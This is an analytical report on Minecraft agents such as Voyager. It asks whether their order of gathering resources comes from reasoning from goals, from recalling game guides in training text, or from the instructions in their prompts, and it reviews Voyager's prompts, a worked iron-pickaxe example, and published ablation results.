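# Do Voyager-style Minecraft agents gather resources by reasoning from goals or by reciting what language models know of the game?

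## Minecraft's order of progress and three explanations of why an agent follows it

Minecraft is a video game set in a world of cubic blocks of earth, wood, stone and ore. The game generates new terrain for each world and has no storyline or final goal. In ordinary play, a newcomer starts with empty hands, breaks blocks to collect materials, and makes tools from them to get materials that cannot be collected by hand. Researchers also use the game to test software agents, including agents that run on large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT.

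Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) described the best known of these agents in *Voyager*. In a new world, Voyager makes wooden tools, then stone tools, then iron ones. It may be reasoning from a goal, working out that an iron item requires a stone pickaxe and then looking for stone. It could also be recalling the order from its language model's training text, which includes many Minecraft guides that give the same order, or following its prompt, which encourages it to look for new things. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how the game works.

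### Mining, crafting, smelting and the tech tree

Players obtain most items by mining, crafting or smelting. Mining means breaking a block so that it drops an item. This includes felling trees, which a player can do with bare fists, according to Digital Trends. Crafting means arranging items on a grid in a fixed pattern, called a recipe, to turn them into something else. Every player carries a two-by-two grid, which is enough to make planks, sticks and a crafting table. The crafting table provides the three-by-three grid needed for pickaxes, furnaces and beds. Smelting means heating an item in a furnace with fuel, for example to turn raw iron into iron ingots.

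The tool a player holds determines what they can mine. Any pickaxe, even a wooden one, can get cobblestone from stone. According to wiki.ronlab.site's *Iron Ore*, a player with a wooden pickaxe can break iron ore in 7.5 seconds but gets nothing; getting raw iron takes a stone pickaxe or better. Diamond ore needs an iron pickaxe. This order of dependence among items is called the tech tree, and Wang and colleagues measure an agent's progress by four of its levels: wooden, stone, iron and diamond tools.

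The order appears throughout writing about the game. Beginners' guides typically start with punching a tree, then move to a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, some stone and a furnace. The game also gives awards in the same order. Minecraft Wiki lists "Stone Age" for collecting the first stone, "Getting an Upgrade" for a stone pickaxe and, later, "Isn't It Iron Pick" for an iron one. The training data of a language model that learned from a large part of the web very probably contains this sequence many times.

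Players can skip steps in this order. According to Minecraft Wiki, a toolsmith's chest in a village has a 41.2% chance of containing an iron pickaxe, and some villagers sell pickaxes for emeralds. But a player who crafts everything from raw materials has to go through wood and stone to reach iron, whatever the player's reasons. An observer who sees an agent go from wood to stone to iron therefore learns very little about what produced the sequence.

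### A language model that plans and a controller that acts

Voyager divides the work between GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and Mineflayer, a software library that turns JavaScript commands into actions in the game. GPT-4 receives a text description of the agent's situation: its inventory, nearby blocks and creatures, health, hunger, position, and the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 then proposes the next task and writes a short program to carry it out. Mineflayer acts as the controller and does the walking, digging and crafting.

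GPT-4 receives the results as text. In one example from Wang and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 reads that the agent needs two more planks to make a stick, and it revises its program. Wang and colleagues measure effort in prompting iterations, each of which is one round of writing code, running it and reading the feedback. GPT-4 judges in a separate query whether the agent has completed the task. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it asks for a different task.

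Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, divide the work between planner and controller slightly differently. In their agent, XENON, the language model chooses one of three actions (mine, craft or smelt) for each item on a list instead of writing code. A controller attempts the action and reports only success or failure. In this report, "Voyager-style agent" covers both designs and means an agent in which a language model proposes tasks or plans in words or code and a separate controller carries them out.

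This division makes it easier to study why an agent collects what it does, because the controller does not choose the items. But an agent may fail to get iron either because its plan was wrong or because the controller failed to carry out a correct plan. A count of items obtained does not separate these cases, so the tasks an agent proposes are often better evidence of how it plans than its inventory.

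### Dependency graphs and instrumental subgoals

Lee and colleagues formally define the tech tree as a directed graph G = (V, E), called the dependency graph, where V is the set of all items and E is a set of arrows. An arrow (u, q, v) means that an agent needs q units of item u to obtain item v. For example, (iron ingot, 3, iron pickaxe) means that an iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots. The graph is acyclic, so no chain of arrows leads from an item back to itself.

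A goal's prerequisite set contains every item with a chain of arrows leading to that goal. To find it, an agent starts at the goal and follows the arrows backward until it reaches items with no incoming arrows, such as logs. XENON plans this way, leaving out what it already holds and adding up the quantities of the rest. Ordinary code does the tracing, while the language model supplies a first draft of the graph and picks actions. An agent can therefore work out what to gather from a goal even though its language model does none of the backward reasoning.

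The graph gives each item a single list of requirements, so it can't represent other ways of getting the item, such as taking it from a toolsmith's chest. This simplification matters little for an agent that crafts what it needs.

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues as a means to another goal, such as a stone pickaxe that a player makes to mine iron. The subgoal is convergent if it serves most goals an agent might have. Money is the usual example from human life, and wood comes close in Minecraft because so many recipes use planks and sticks. Writers on AI safety have used this idea to argue that agents with very different goals would still tend to acquire resources, which is why an agent that gathers resources in a game attracts attention beyond the game.

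Minecraft's recipes make wood useful for most goals, even when an agent collects it out of habit or because its prompt asked for wood. To show that wood is an instrumental subgoal *for the agent*, an experimenter has to show that the agent collects it because of what it leads to.

### Three explanations of an acquisition

Suppose that a Voyager-style agent has just mined some iron ore.

One explanation, recitation, is that the agent gathers resources in the order it remembers humans following, even when the goal or the rules change. On this account, the language model produces "mine iron" after "craft a stone pickaxe" because that is what usually comes next in writing about Minecraft.

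In goal-derived gathering, the agent mines iron because it has worked out, from what it believes the game's rules to be, that its current goal requires iron. Those beliefs may be false, but they and the goal together determine what the agent collects, so a change in either would change what it collects.

Instructed acquisition is gathering that the prompt asks for. If a prompt tells the agent to look for rare resources and the agent looks for diamonds, it is following instructions, and we don't need to assume it reasoned from a further goal to explain the search.

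The three explanations can mix, even within a single task. An agent whose prompt asks for diamonds may work out that it needs an iron pickaxe, in which case the diamond is an instructed acquisition and the pickaxe is a goal-derived one. Or the agent may pick its next goal by recitation ("after stone tools come iron tools") and then work out correctly what that goal requires.

Recitation and goal-derived gathering also share a source, because reasoning from a goal requires beliefs about recipes, and a language model that has never played takes those beliefs from its training text. For example, early versions of the game let a player make a bed from wool of mixed colours, but according to Minecraft Wiki, the colours have had to match since version 1.12 of the Java edition. A language model that learned the old rule might reason correctly from "bed" to "three blocks of wool", send the agent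 after one white sheep and two black ones, and fail because the remembered rule was out of date. So the presence of remembered knowledge does not by itself show that an agent is reciting. The issue is whether the model reasons with that knowledge to produce the plan or only repeats it.

### An iron pickaxe from nothing

A worked example shows why ordinary play cannot distinguish between the explanations. Suppose an agent starts with nothing and has to make an iron pickaxe. According to Minecraft Wiki, every basic pickaxe takes two sticks and three units of its material: planks for a wooden one, cobblestone for a stone one, ingots for an iron one. One log makes four planks, two planks make four sticks, and a crafting table takes four planks. A furnace takes eight cobblestone, and one piece of coal smelts eight items, according to Minecraft 101's *Furnaces and Smelting*.

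Counting backward from the goal gives the totals. The three pickaxes (wooden, stone and iron) take two sticks each, or six in all. Sticks come in batches of four, so the agent must make two batches, which use four planks. The crafting table takes another four planks and the wooden pickaxe three, for a total of eleven. Three logs are enough, since they make twelve planks. The stone pickaxe and the furnace together take 3 + 8 = 11 cobblestone. The iron pickaxe takes three ingots, which require three raw iron, and one coal is more than enough to smelt them.

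Played forward, the same count looks like this.

| Step | Uses up | Materials in hand afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Break 3 logs by hand | nothing | 3 logs |
| Make planks | 3 logs | 12 planks |
| Make a crafting table | 4 planks | 8 planks |
| Make two batches of sticks | 4 planks | 4 planks, 8 sticks |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | 1 plank, 6 sticks |
| Mine 11 stone and 1 coal | nothing | 1 plank, 6 sticks, 11 cobblestone, 1 coal |
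| Make a stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | 1 plank, 4 sticks, 8 cobblestone, 1 coal |
| Make a furnace | 8 cobblestone | 1 plank, 4 sticks, 1 coal |
| Mine 3 iron ore with the stone pickaxe | nothing | 1 plank, 4 sticks, 1 coal, 3 raw iron |
| Smelt the iron | 3 raw iron, 1 coal | 1 plank, 4 sticks, 3 iron ingots |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 3 ingots, 2 sticks | 1 plank, 2 sticks |

The materials to gather are therefore 3 logs, 11 cobblestone, 3 raw iron and 1 coal. Coal is optional, since planks cut from a fourth log could fuel the furnace instead. The prerequisite set has eleven members: log, plank, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace, coal, raw iron and iron ingot.

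An agent that reasons backward from the iron pickaxe arrives at this list, and so does an agent that repeats the opening of a beginners' guide, because the people who wrote the guides had already done the reasoning. An experimenter therefore can't distinguish the two agents by recording more runs of this task.

### Changing the rules, then the goal

Suppose that a wooden pickaxe is enough to mine iron ore. The game briefly had no stone-pickaxe requirement, which its developer added on 1 February 2010, three days after pickaxes first became craftable. Without that requirement, the arrow into raw iron in the dependency graph starts at the wooden pickaxe, and no chain of arrows leads from the stone pickaxe to the goal. An agent that knows the new rule and reasons from its goal therefore skips the stone pickaxe, while an agent that recites the usual order still makes it.

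The difference is easy to miss in a tally of raw materials. The reasoning agent needs 8 cobblestone where it used to need 11, but it still needs 3 logs, because it uses nine planks and two logs make only eight. Whether the agent makes a stone pickaxe is a clearer sign, but not a conclusive one, because a stone pickaxe also mines faster. At the game's present speeds (7.5 seconds for each block of iron ore with a wooden pickaxe, 1.15 with a stone one), an agent would save about 19 seconds over three blocks and might reasonably decide that this is worth three cobblestone and two sticks.

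A rule change that makes old recipes fail gives a clearer result than one that makes them wasteful, because an agent that recites the old recipes gets stuck. The paper introducing ADAM, another Minecraft agent, reports a test of Voyager with recipes altered in this way. Any such test has to give the agent some way to learn the new rule. Otherwise, an agent that reasons will start from the old rule and behave exactly like one that recites.

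The other change replaces the goal and keeps the rules the same. According to Minecraft 101's *Beds*, a bed takes three planks and three blocks of wool, and killing a sheep yields one block. With four more planks for a crafting table, the agent needs seven planks, or two logs. The prerequisites shrink to logs, planks, a crafting table and wool, with no pickaxe, stone, coal or iron. An agent that sets out to make a bed and begins by digging for cobblestone is not reasoning from its goal.

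An agent that passes this test may still be relying on memory. The web has guides to making beds as well as pickaxes, so a language model could have memorized a separate routine for each popular goal. The agent would then gather different resources for different goals while still, in a sense, reciting. Changing the recipes would reveal this, because the memorized routines would no longer work. Altered rules are therefore a stronger test of reasoning than a changed goal, which mainly rules out a single fixed order of progress.

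To detect instructed acquisition, an experimenter deletes the request for resources from the prompt and leaves another goal in place. If the request were the only goal, an agent that reasons from its goals would stop gathering once it was deleted, just as an agent following instructions would.

| Explanation | Rules change (a wooden pickaxe can mine iron ore) | Goal changes (a bed, no longer an iron pickaxe) | Prompt no longer asks for resources, but a goal remains |
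|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | The agent still makes a stone pickaxe | The agent still works through pickaxes and stone | Gathering continues in the usual order |
| Goal-derived gathering | The agent can skip the stone pickaxe once it believes the new rule | The agent gathers 2 logs and 3 wool | The agent gathers only what the remaining goal needs |
| Instructed acquisition | The agent seeks the same resources, by whatever route it knows | The agent still seeks the resources, as long as the prompt asks for them | The agent stops seeking those resources |

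## What Voyager's prompt asks for and where its next task comes from

Voyager's prompt includes several instructions to gather resources, and other parts of the system supply knowledge of the game. Wang and colleagues published the agent's main prompts and pseudocode for its main loop, so a reader can trace many of its acquisitions to one of these sources.

### One cycle of Voyager

A cycle begins with the automatic curriculum, which prompts GPT-4 to write out some reasoning and then name the agent's next task, such as "Craft 1 stone shovel".

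Voyager then searches its skill library, which holds the programs that solved earlier tasks. When Voyager stores a program, GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, writes a short description of it. Another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. To search the library for the stone shovel task, GPT-3.5 first writes a general suggestion for how to make the shovel. Voyager then retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match that suggestion and any feedback from the game.

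GPT-4 next writes a program for the task, and Mineflayer runs it. Wang and colleagues' example of the missing planks comes from this task, in which the agent is also two sticks short. GPT-4's revised program counts the sticks, then the planks, and sends the agent to mine a log if it is short of both.

A separate GPT-4 query, called the critic, judges each attempt and suggests what to do if the task isn't complete. If the task succeeds, Voyager adds the program to the skill library and the task to a list of completed tasks. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager puts the task on a list of failed tasks.

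Voyager puts the game's messages in the prompt for writing code, not in the curriculum prompt, and clears them before the next task. The curriculum prompt contains the agent's current state, the tasks that succeeded or failed and, later in a run, some general questions and answers about Minecraft. An acquisition can therefore start either when GPT-4 names a curriculum task, such as mining iron ore, or when it writes a program step that fetches something the task requires.

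### Gathering inside a task

Once GPT-4 has a task, much of what the agent gathers follows from that goal. The agent mines a log because it needs planks, and it needs planks because the task is to make a shovel. According to the prompt for writing code, GPT-4's program should check for the items it needs and, if any are missing, "first collect the required items". GPT-4 has to work out which items those are.

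Only some of the programs GPT-4 writes check for what they need. Wang and colleagues print five programs from the skill library. Three look for something the task requires and get it if it is missing: a log for making planks, a furnace for smelting iron and a rod for catching fish. The other two assume the agent already has an iron pickaxe or a bucket. Even the program for planks would fail as printed if the agent started without a log, because after mining one it still uses the result of its earlier, empty search to choose the type of plank.

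A stored program can also repeat earlier reasoning without a new decision by GPT-4. If a later program calls the stored program for smelting iron and the agent has no furnace, the smelting code makes one. When GPT-4 wrote that code, it had already worked out why the agent would need a furnace.

The agent gathers all these resources for a task the curriculum has already chosen. An agent that correctly works out how to make a stone shovel may have picked the shovel by reciting a guide or following its prompt, so the choice of tasks needs a separate explanation.

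### The curriculum prompt

Wang and colleagues wrote the curriculum prompt in the voice of a player who asks GPT-4 for the next immediate task. The player's ultimate goal is to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide variety of tasks and become better at Minecraft than anyone else. The prompt also includes a template for the agent's state, followed by eight numbered criteria.

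| Criterion | What it tells GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Act as a mentor and choose a task that suits the player's progress |
| 2 | Be very specific about what to collect, craft or kill |
| 3 | Answer with one short phrase, such as "mine", "craft", "smelt", "kill", "cook" or "equip" followed by what and, usually, how many |
| 4 | Avoid tasks that are too hard for the player's present resources and skills |
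| 5 | Propose something novel and interesting: the player should look for rare resources, upgrade equipment and tools with better materials, and discover new things |
| 6 | Repeat a task only when a harder task requires more resources |
| 7 | Do not ask the player to build or dig a shelter, even at night |
| 8 | Avoid tasks whose success the player's status cannot confirm, including all placing, building, planting and trading |

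Criterion 5 asks for resources most directly. It calls for upgrading tools with better materials, which in Minecraft means going from wood to stone to iron to diamond. The criterion doesn't name these materials or their order, so GPT-4 has to supply them. When Voyager looks for diamonds, it is following the prompt's instruction to seek something rare, but the choice of diamonds draws on GPT-4's knowledge of the game.

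Most of the phrases in criterion 3 also describe ways to acquire items. Mining, crafting, smelting and cooking all add a new item to the inventory, and killing a creature usually does too. Of the six verbs, only "equip" refers to using something the agent already has. *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* (2026), a set of notes on Voyager's public code, credits the curriculum with preventing idle wandering by keeping the agent on tasks that advance the game.

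Criteria 7 and 8 rule out much of what players do besides collecting. Monsters come out at night, so a player who reasons from the goal of staying alive would probably want a shelter. Voyager has less need of one, because Wang and colleagues revive the agent with its inventory intact whenever it dies. We therefore can't tell from the lack of shelters in its task list whether GPT-4 would infer that one is useful. Criterion 8 is practical, because the agent has no vision and so the critic can't look at a finished wall. But it also bans trading, so the agent can't take the shortcut through the tech tree of buying a pickaxe from a villager.

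The critic relies on items even for tasks that aren't about collecting. In one example in its prompt, the critic infers from rotten flesh in the inventory that the player has killed a zombie. So Voyager tends to record success when the agent has gained an item.

Criterion 6 comes closest to describing an instrumental subgoal, because it allows the player to gather more of a resource when a more difficult task requires it. The prompt includes the general idea that resources serve later tasks, and GPT-4 has to decide which resource to gather and for which task.

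The template also includes narrower instructions for GPT-4 to ask the player to put on any better armour in the inventory and to open any chest whose contents are unknown.

The prompt ends with a single example answer. Its reasoning is that the inventory is empty, so the player should chop down a tree for wood, and its task is to obtain a wood log. The example bases the task on the current situation and mentions no later goal for the wood. It also supplies the first step of the tech tree. In the pseudocode, GPT-4 proposes the first task in the same way as every later one. Even if the released program fixed a wood log as the first task, the evidence would hardly change, because a model that copied the example would propose the same task.

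### Knowledge from the web

Voyager's prompt asks for better tools, and the fact that stone tools are better than wooden ones comes from GPT-4's training text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the curriculum "capitalizes on the internet-scale knowledge contained within GPT-4".

Voyager also draws on this kind of knowledge by having GPT-3.5 write and answer questions. Given the agent's state, GPT-3.5 writes five to ten questions, each with a concept attached, such as "wooden pickaxe". Voyager can use the concept to look up a Minecraft wiki page. GPT-3.5 then answers from that page, if there is one, and from its own knowledge of the game. The questions and answers go into the curriculum prompt above the agent's state. Wang and colleagues say the wiki is optional because GPT-3.5 already understands the game's mechanics well.

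Some of the prompt's sample questions are almost direct requests for the usual order of progress. After the agent crafts a wooden pickaxe, for example, one suggested question is which tasks a player could do next. Another is about the benefits of a stone pickaxe over a wooden one. If GPT-3.5 replies that players usually make a stone pickaxe next, and GPT-4 then proposes making one, the agent is following an order that a language model recalled from text.

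The same prompt lists "What are the resources you need the most currently?" as a bad question. The stated reason is that it depends on the player's inventory, which is not included in the query used to answer the questions. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it means the answers contain general facts about Minecraft and no advice on what this agent lacks. GPT-4 has to relate those facts to what the agent lacks when it picks the task.

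### What GPT-4 sees during the first tasks

Voyager gives GPT-4 only some of this information at the start. It follows a warm-up schedule, adding the rest to the curriculum prompt as the agent completes tasks.

| Completed tasks | Information that the curriculum prompt includes from then on |
|---|---|
| 0 | Core inventory, equipment, nearby blocks, position |
| 5 | Nearby creatures |
| 7 | Full inventory |
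| 10 | Other blocks seen recently, biome (the type of landscape) |
| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, questions and answers from GPT-3.5 |

The core inventory lists only logs, planks, sticks, crafting tables, furnaces, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords and axes. Apart from dirt, these are materials and tools used early in an ordinary game, or things that help to make them. Wang and colleagues say that the schedule makes the curriculum start with basic skills before moving on to more intricate ones. People who knew the usual order of progress therefore helped to produce that order in the curriculum by choosing what GPT-4 would see.

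For example, a sample inventory in the paper contains four raw iron, a piece of coal, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and several other items. After seven tasks, the prompt would list all of these, and GPT-4 could easily propose smelting the iron. Before then, the core view would show the coal, furnace and pickaxe but not the iron, so GPT-4 would have to infer from the list of completed tasks that the agent had any.

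The schedule also limits what the self-asked questions can explain. Voyager made its first stone tool after an average of 11 prompting iterations, and every task takes at least one iteration. On average, the agent therefore reached stone tools before completing 15 tasks, when GPT-3.5's answers were not yet in the curriculum prompt. The choice of early tasks, from wood to stone, depends on the prompt and GPT-4's own knowledge. GPT-3.5 could still have influenced how the agent carried out those tasks, because its suggestions also go into the prompts for writing and checking code.

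### Recipes in functions, examples and error messages

To craft an iron pickaxe, GPT-4 writes a program that calls a function named craftItem with the item's name. The function gets matching recipes from Mineflayer and carries out the first one. Writing the program therefore requires knowing the item's name and which materials the agent should have ready, but not the pattern of the recipe.

The prompts also reveal some of those materials. Comments in the code-writing prompt show that two oak logs make eight planks, that raw iron smelts into an ingot with planks as fuel, and that iron ore usually lies underground. They also show that crafting requires a crafting table and smelting requires a furnace. An example in the critic's prompt gives the full recipe for a wooden pickaxe (three planks and two sticks). Another shows an inventory with five raw iron and a stone pickaxe but doesn't explain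 that the pickaxe was needed to mine the iron.

These facts cover many of the steps to an iron pickaxe, but they go to the queries that write and check programs. The curriculum prompt contains no recipes, so when GPT-4 proposes a furnace soon after the first cobblestone, the connection between the two must come from somewhere else.

Error messages fill in more of the dependency graph while the agent plays. For example, a message that the agent needs seven more iron ingots to make an iron chestplate gives one link in the graph and the number of ingots still missing. *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* notes that craftItem reports missing requirements in the game's chat, which Voyager passes on to GPT-4.

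An agent with no memory of the recipes could use such messages to work backward. It would try to make a stone shovel and read that it needed sticks, then try to make sticks and read that it needed planks. It would then be gathering resources by reasoning from its goal, using facts supplied by the game. So when Voyager gathers the right materials for a task, we can't tell from the result alone whether GPT-4 remembered the recipe or read it in a message. With altered recipes, the messages would help only if they reflected the new rules.

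The messages are less useful for rules about tools. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, but this rule does not appear in any recipe. According to the same notes, the mining function returns a warning to explore first when it finds no suitable block nearby, which does not help an agent standing next to iron ore with the wrong pickaxe. GPT-4 has to recall the rule or infer it from a failed attempt.

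### Sorting a run of tasks by source

The program names in Voyager's published skill library give an idea of the tasks it takes on. The table below arranges some of the names listed in *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* into an illustrative run, in a made-up order, and adds the log from the shovel example. Each row gives the source that seems to contribute most.

| Acquisition or task | Main source | Why |
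|---|---|---|
| Mine a wood log | Instruction | It is the prompt's only example answer |
| Craft a crafting table | Model knowledge | The curriculum prompt does not mention that tools require one |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | Model knowledge | The prompt asks for better tools but does not name a first one |
| Mine ten cobblestone | Model knowledge | GPT-4 has to know that stone comes next and what it is for |
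| Craft a stone pickaxe | Instruction and model knowledge | The prompt asks for upgrades, and GPT-4 knows that stone is better than wood |
| Mine another log while making a stone shovel | Game feedback | A message reports that the agent is short of planks |
| Kill a pig | Observed surroundings | The list of nearby creatures includes a pig |
| Collect five cactus blocks | Observed surroundings | The list of nearby blocks includes cactus |
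| Open a chest and check its contents | Instruction and observed surroundings | The prompt asks the player to open unknown chests, and there is one in view |
| Equip iron armour | Instruction | The prompt asks for this whenever the inventory holds better armour |

Most of the rows mix sources to some degree. The agent can't mine a log without a tree nearby, and it has no reason to prefer cactus to more dirt unless the prompt asks for new things. Still, the steps in the tech tree rely most on GPT-4's knowledge, since the prompt asks the agent to advance but GPT-4 supplies the order of the steps.

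Tasks that depend on surroundings count against the simplest form of recitation, in which an agent repeats one fixed list. Wang and colleagues argue that a good agent should learn to harvest sand and cactus before iron if it finds itself in a desert. Voyager has the information to adapt in this way even in its first tasks, when GPT-4 receives the names of nearby blocks such as sand but not yet the name of the biome. One of Voyager's three runs passed through a desert, and the agent obtained sand, cactus and green dye, though the published list of items doesn't show whether it got them before iron.

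But an agent that adapts to a desert isn't necessarily reasoning from a goal. It may collect cactus because cactus is nearby and new, without planning to use it. It may also be drawing on guides to playing in a desert, since the web has those too.

### Novelty search and curiosity

Wang and colleagues instead call the curriculum an in-context form of novelty search and say that curiosity drives it. In novelty search, a program looks for behaviour unlike anything it has produced before, without trying to get closer to a fixed target. "In-context" means that Voyager does this through the text of its prompt, without changing the language model.

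The description fits the design in several ways. The agent has no final item to reach. GPT-4 sees what the agent has already done and is prompted to propose something new. To encourage varied tasks, Wang and colleagues also set GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, slightly above zero for the curriculum and to zero everywhere else.

The Voyager paper also says that the curriculum unfolds "in a bottom-up fashion", with each task based on the agent's current state and progress. It contrasts this with earlier Minecraft agents that start from a high-level task and break it into subgoals by following recipes. Those agents plan from the goal back to its prerequisites, as goal-derived gathering requires. By the paper's account, then, Voyager's curriculum mostly doesn't choose tasks by reasoning back from a distant goal.

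"Novel" here means new to this agent in this run. An iron pickaxe is novel to an agent that has never made one, although millions of players have. Voyager can therefore search for novelty while reciting the order in which human players usually progress. GPT-4 can use the list of completed tasks to rule out what is no longer new, and what it remembers of the game to choose what to try next. The search for novelty explains why the agent keeps taking on new tasks, but it doesn't explain the order from wood to stone to iron.

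A curriculum can order tasks without a language model's knowledge of the game. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Farhi and colleagues (2021) trained Minecraft agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves through trial, error and reward. Their curriculum chose tasks by learning progress, which they define as a change in the agent's probability of succeeding at a task. For example, if the agent is starting to make wooden pickaxes more reliably, that task is worth practising. People still chose the items, as Wang and colleagues point out, but the curriculum used the agent's own results to select which ones to work on.

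Such a curriculum would probably also put wood before stone and stone before iron, because an agent can't make progress on iron until it can make the tools for it. So the usual order alone doesn't prove that an agent is reciting. The reason to suspect recitation in Voyager's case is that GPT-4 can name the next step before the agent has learned anything about it by playing.

### When collecting is the goal

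The aim of discovering many diverse things makes it hard to tell means from ends. Suppose the agent counts the different items it has held. A stone pickaxe adds one to the count, even if the agent never uses it. The pickaxe also lets the agent mine iron, which leads to many more items. Either reason would be enough to make the pickaxe, so making it doesn't show that the agent made it to get iron.

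Acquiring items is thus partly Voyager's goal and not only a means to it. Wang and colleagues gave the agents they compared it with an even more direct instruction, to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Items might be just a means only for the last part of Voyager's ultimate goal, becoming the best Minecraft player in the world, and GPT-4 has to decide what being the best player involves.

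Deleting criterion 5 from the prompt would therefore not fairly test whether Voyager gathers without instructions, because the request for diverse discoveries would remain, and an agent could satisfy it by collecting one of everything. An experimenter would have to replace the ultimate goal with one that isn't measured in items, such as reaching a distant place, and then see what the agent still collected.

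Even without a new experiment, the quantities an agent gathers are some evidence of whether it is working toward a goal. An agent that seeks only variety has no reason to mine ten more cobblestone after the first. An agent that mines exactly as many as a later item requires is probably gathering them to make that item. The task list that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand for one comparison includes 11 cobblestone and 3 iron ore, the same totals you get by working backward from an iron pickaxe.

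The programs in Voyager's skill library are less exact. According to *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research*, one of them mines eight cobblestone, the number needed for a furnace. But others mine five coal, five copper, five iron and five lapis lazuli, although these materials have very different uses. The repeated fives look more like a habitual small quantity than amounts calculated from recipes. Even the eight may not have been calculated, because a furnace guide would also give that number.

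## What Voyager collected and what its ablations show

In 2023 Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 prompting iterations each, using OpenAI's gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items in the three runs, an average of 63. It did about as well with gpt-4-0613, a slightly later version of GPT-4.

Both models are long out of date, so these scores are a poor guide to what a language model could do in Minecraft today. The experiment's comparisons are still useful. Wang and colleagues kept the game the same and replaced either one part of the agent or the whole agent.

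### Voyager and three other agents

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods for getting a language model to act, which they had to adapt to Minecraft. In ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In Reflexion, it also reflects on its mistakes. AutoGPT breaks a large goal into subgoals and works through them.

| Agent | Different items in each run | Iterations to first wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
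|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 92 | 94 | 135 | none |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | none | none | none | none |
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | none | none | none | none |

According to the preprint, Voyager collected 3.3 times as many items as earlier methods, while the abstract of Wang and colleagues' 2024 journal version gives 3.1. The item lists in the preprint add up to 188 for Voyager and 58 for AutoGPT, a ratio of 3.2. The difference is too small to matter here.

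AutoGPT's tool times need more caution. Wang and colleagues report that all three of its runs made iron tools, but their item list for one run contains no tools. That run may have made its tools after iteration 160. The reported time for iron tools is 135 ± 103 iterations, and if 103 is a standard deviation, at least one of the three values must be above 160. Voyager reportedly reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, but one slow AutoGPT run may therefore account for much of that lead.

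Even so, the gap in items is large, and a lack of knowledge about Minecraft doesn't explain it. AutoGPT used GPT-4 to choose its subgoals. ReAct and Reflexion never made a pickaxe. Wang and colleagues don't say which model ran those two agents, but any GPT model of the time could probably have said that a pickaxe comes after a crafting table.

Reflexion is the most informative of the three because it shared many of Voyager's components. It received the game's messages, the program errors and the verdicts of Voyager's critic, but it had no skill library and no curriculum. When Wang and colleagues removed only the skill library from Voyager, the agent still made iron tools in every run, after 29 iterations on average. Unless Reflexion ran on a weaker model, the curriculum probably accounts for most of the difference between Reflexion and Voyager. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instruction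 to get as many items as possible was too abstract for the other agents to act on. GPT-4 seems to have needed repeated prompting for one small next step, whether it was reciting the order of progress or reasoning it out.

### Replacing parts of Voyager

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to show what that part contributes. Wang and colleagues tried six kinds of ablation and counted the items the agent discovered.

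| Change to Voyager | What still did the rest of the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draw each task at random from 101 items | GPT-4 wrote and checked the code | 93% fewer items |
| Follow a list of ten tasks written by hand | GPT-4 wrote and checked the code | Fewer items |
| Have GPT-3.5 write the code | GPT-4 chose the tasks and checked the results | GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many items |
| Remove the critic | GPT-4 chose the tasks and wrote the code | 73% fewer items |
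| Remove the game's messages, or the program errors | GPT-4 chose the tasks, wrote the code and checked it | Fewer items, but a smaller loss than without the critic |
| Remove the skill library | GPT-4 chose the tasks, wrote the code and checked it | Progress levels off late in the run |

The random curriculum used items that Voyager had obtained in other runs, so every task was possible in principle. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to some tasks being too hard when the agent attempts them out of order. If they measured the drop from 63 items, the agent obtained about four with the random curriculum.

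That number is surprisingly low for an agent that can reason backward from a goal. Suppose the random task is to make iron boots. An agent that worked out and gathered everything the boots require would end up with eleven different items, from logs to iron ingots to the boots themselves. Voyager moves on after four failed rounds, so it can try at least 40 tasks in 160 iterations, and one such success would beat the reported result. The code-writing prompt includes an instruction to collect whatever is missing, but GPT-4 could not write a program covering a whole chain of prerequisites and debug it in four rounds.

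GPT-4 may have known the prerequisite steps but failed to program them all at once. The automatic curriculum avoids this problem by proposing tasks that are one or two steps from what the agent already has, so GPT-4 rarely has to plan a long chain within a task. The ablation therefore shows that Voyager depends on a sensible order of tasks, but not how GPT-4 came up with that order.

The hand-written curriculum is close to a test of pure recitation, because it makes the agent follow a fixed human order, from three logs through a crafting table, pickaxes and a furnace to one diamond. Wang and colleagues point out that such a list takes expertise to write and ignores the agent's situation. But counting different items is an unfair way to judge it, because an agent that completed the whole list would have made or mined about a dozen kinds of item, plus whatever it picked up by accident, before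 running out of tasks. A fairer comparison would measure how quickly each agent reached a diamond.

In the GPT-3.5 experiment, GPT-4 still proposed the tasks, and GPT-3.5 replaced it only for writing code. The agent found about 11 items instead of 63, a drop of more than 80% with no change in the model that plans. The result therefore doesn't show that a weaker model plans worse.

Removing the game's messages is a more direct test of where GPT-4 gets its recipes. An agent that learned recipes mainly from these messages should do very badly without them. Wang and colleagues found that removing the critic, which cut the agent's item count by 73%, did more harm than removing any other kind of feedback, so removing the messages must have cut the count by less. GPT-4 apparently knew many recipes already, although the critic, which is also GPT-4, could have supplied some of them in its advice.

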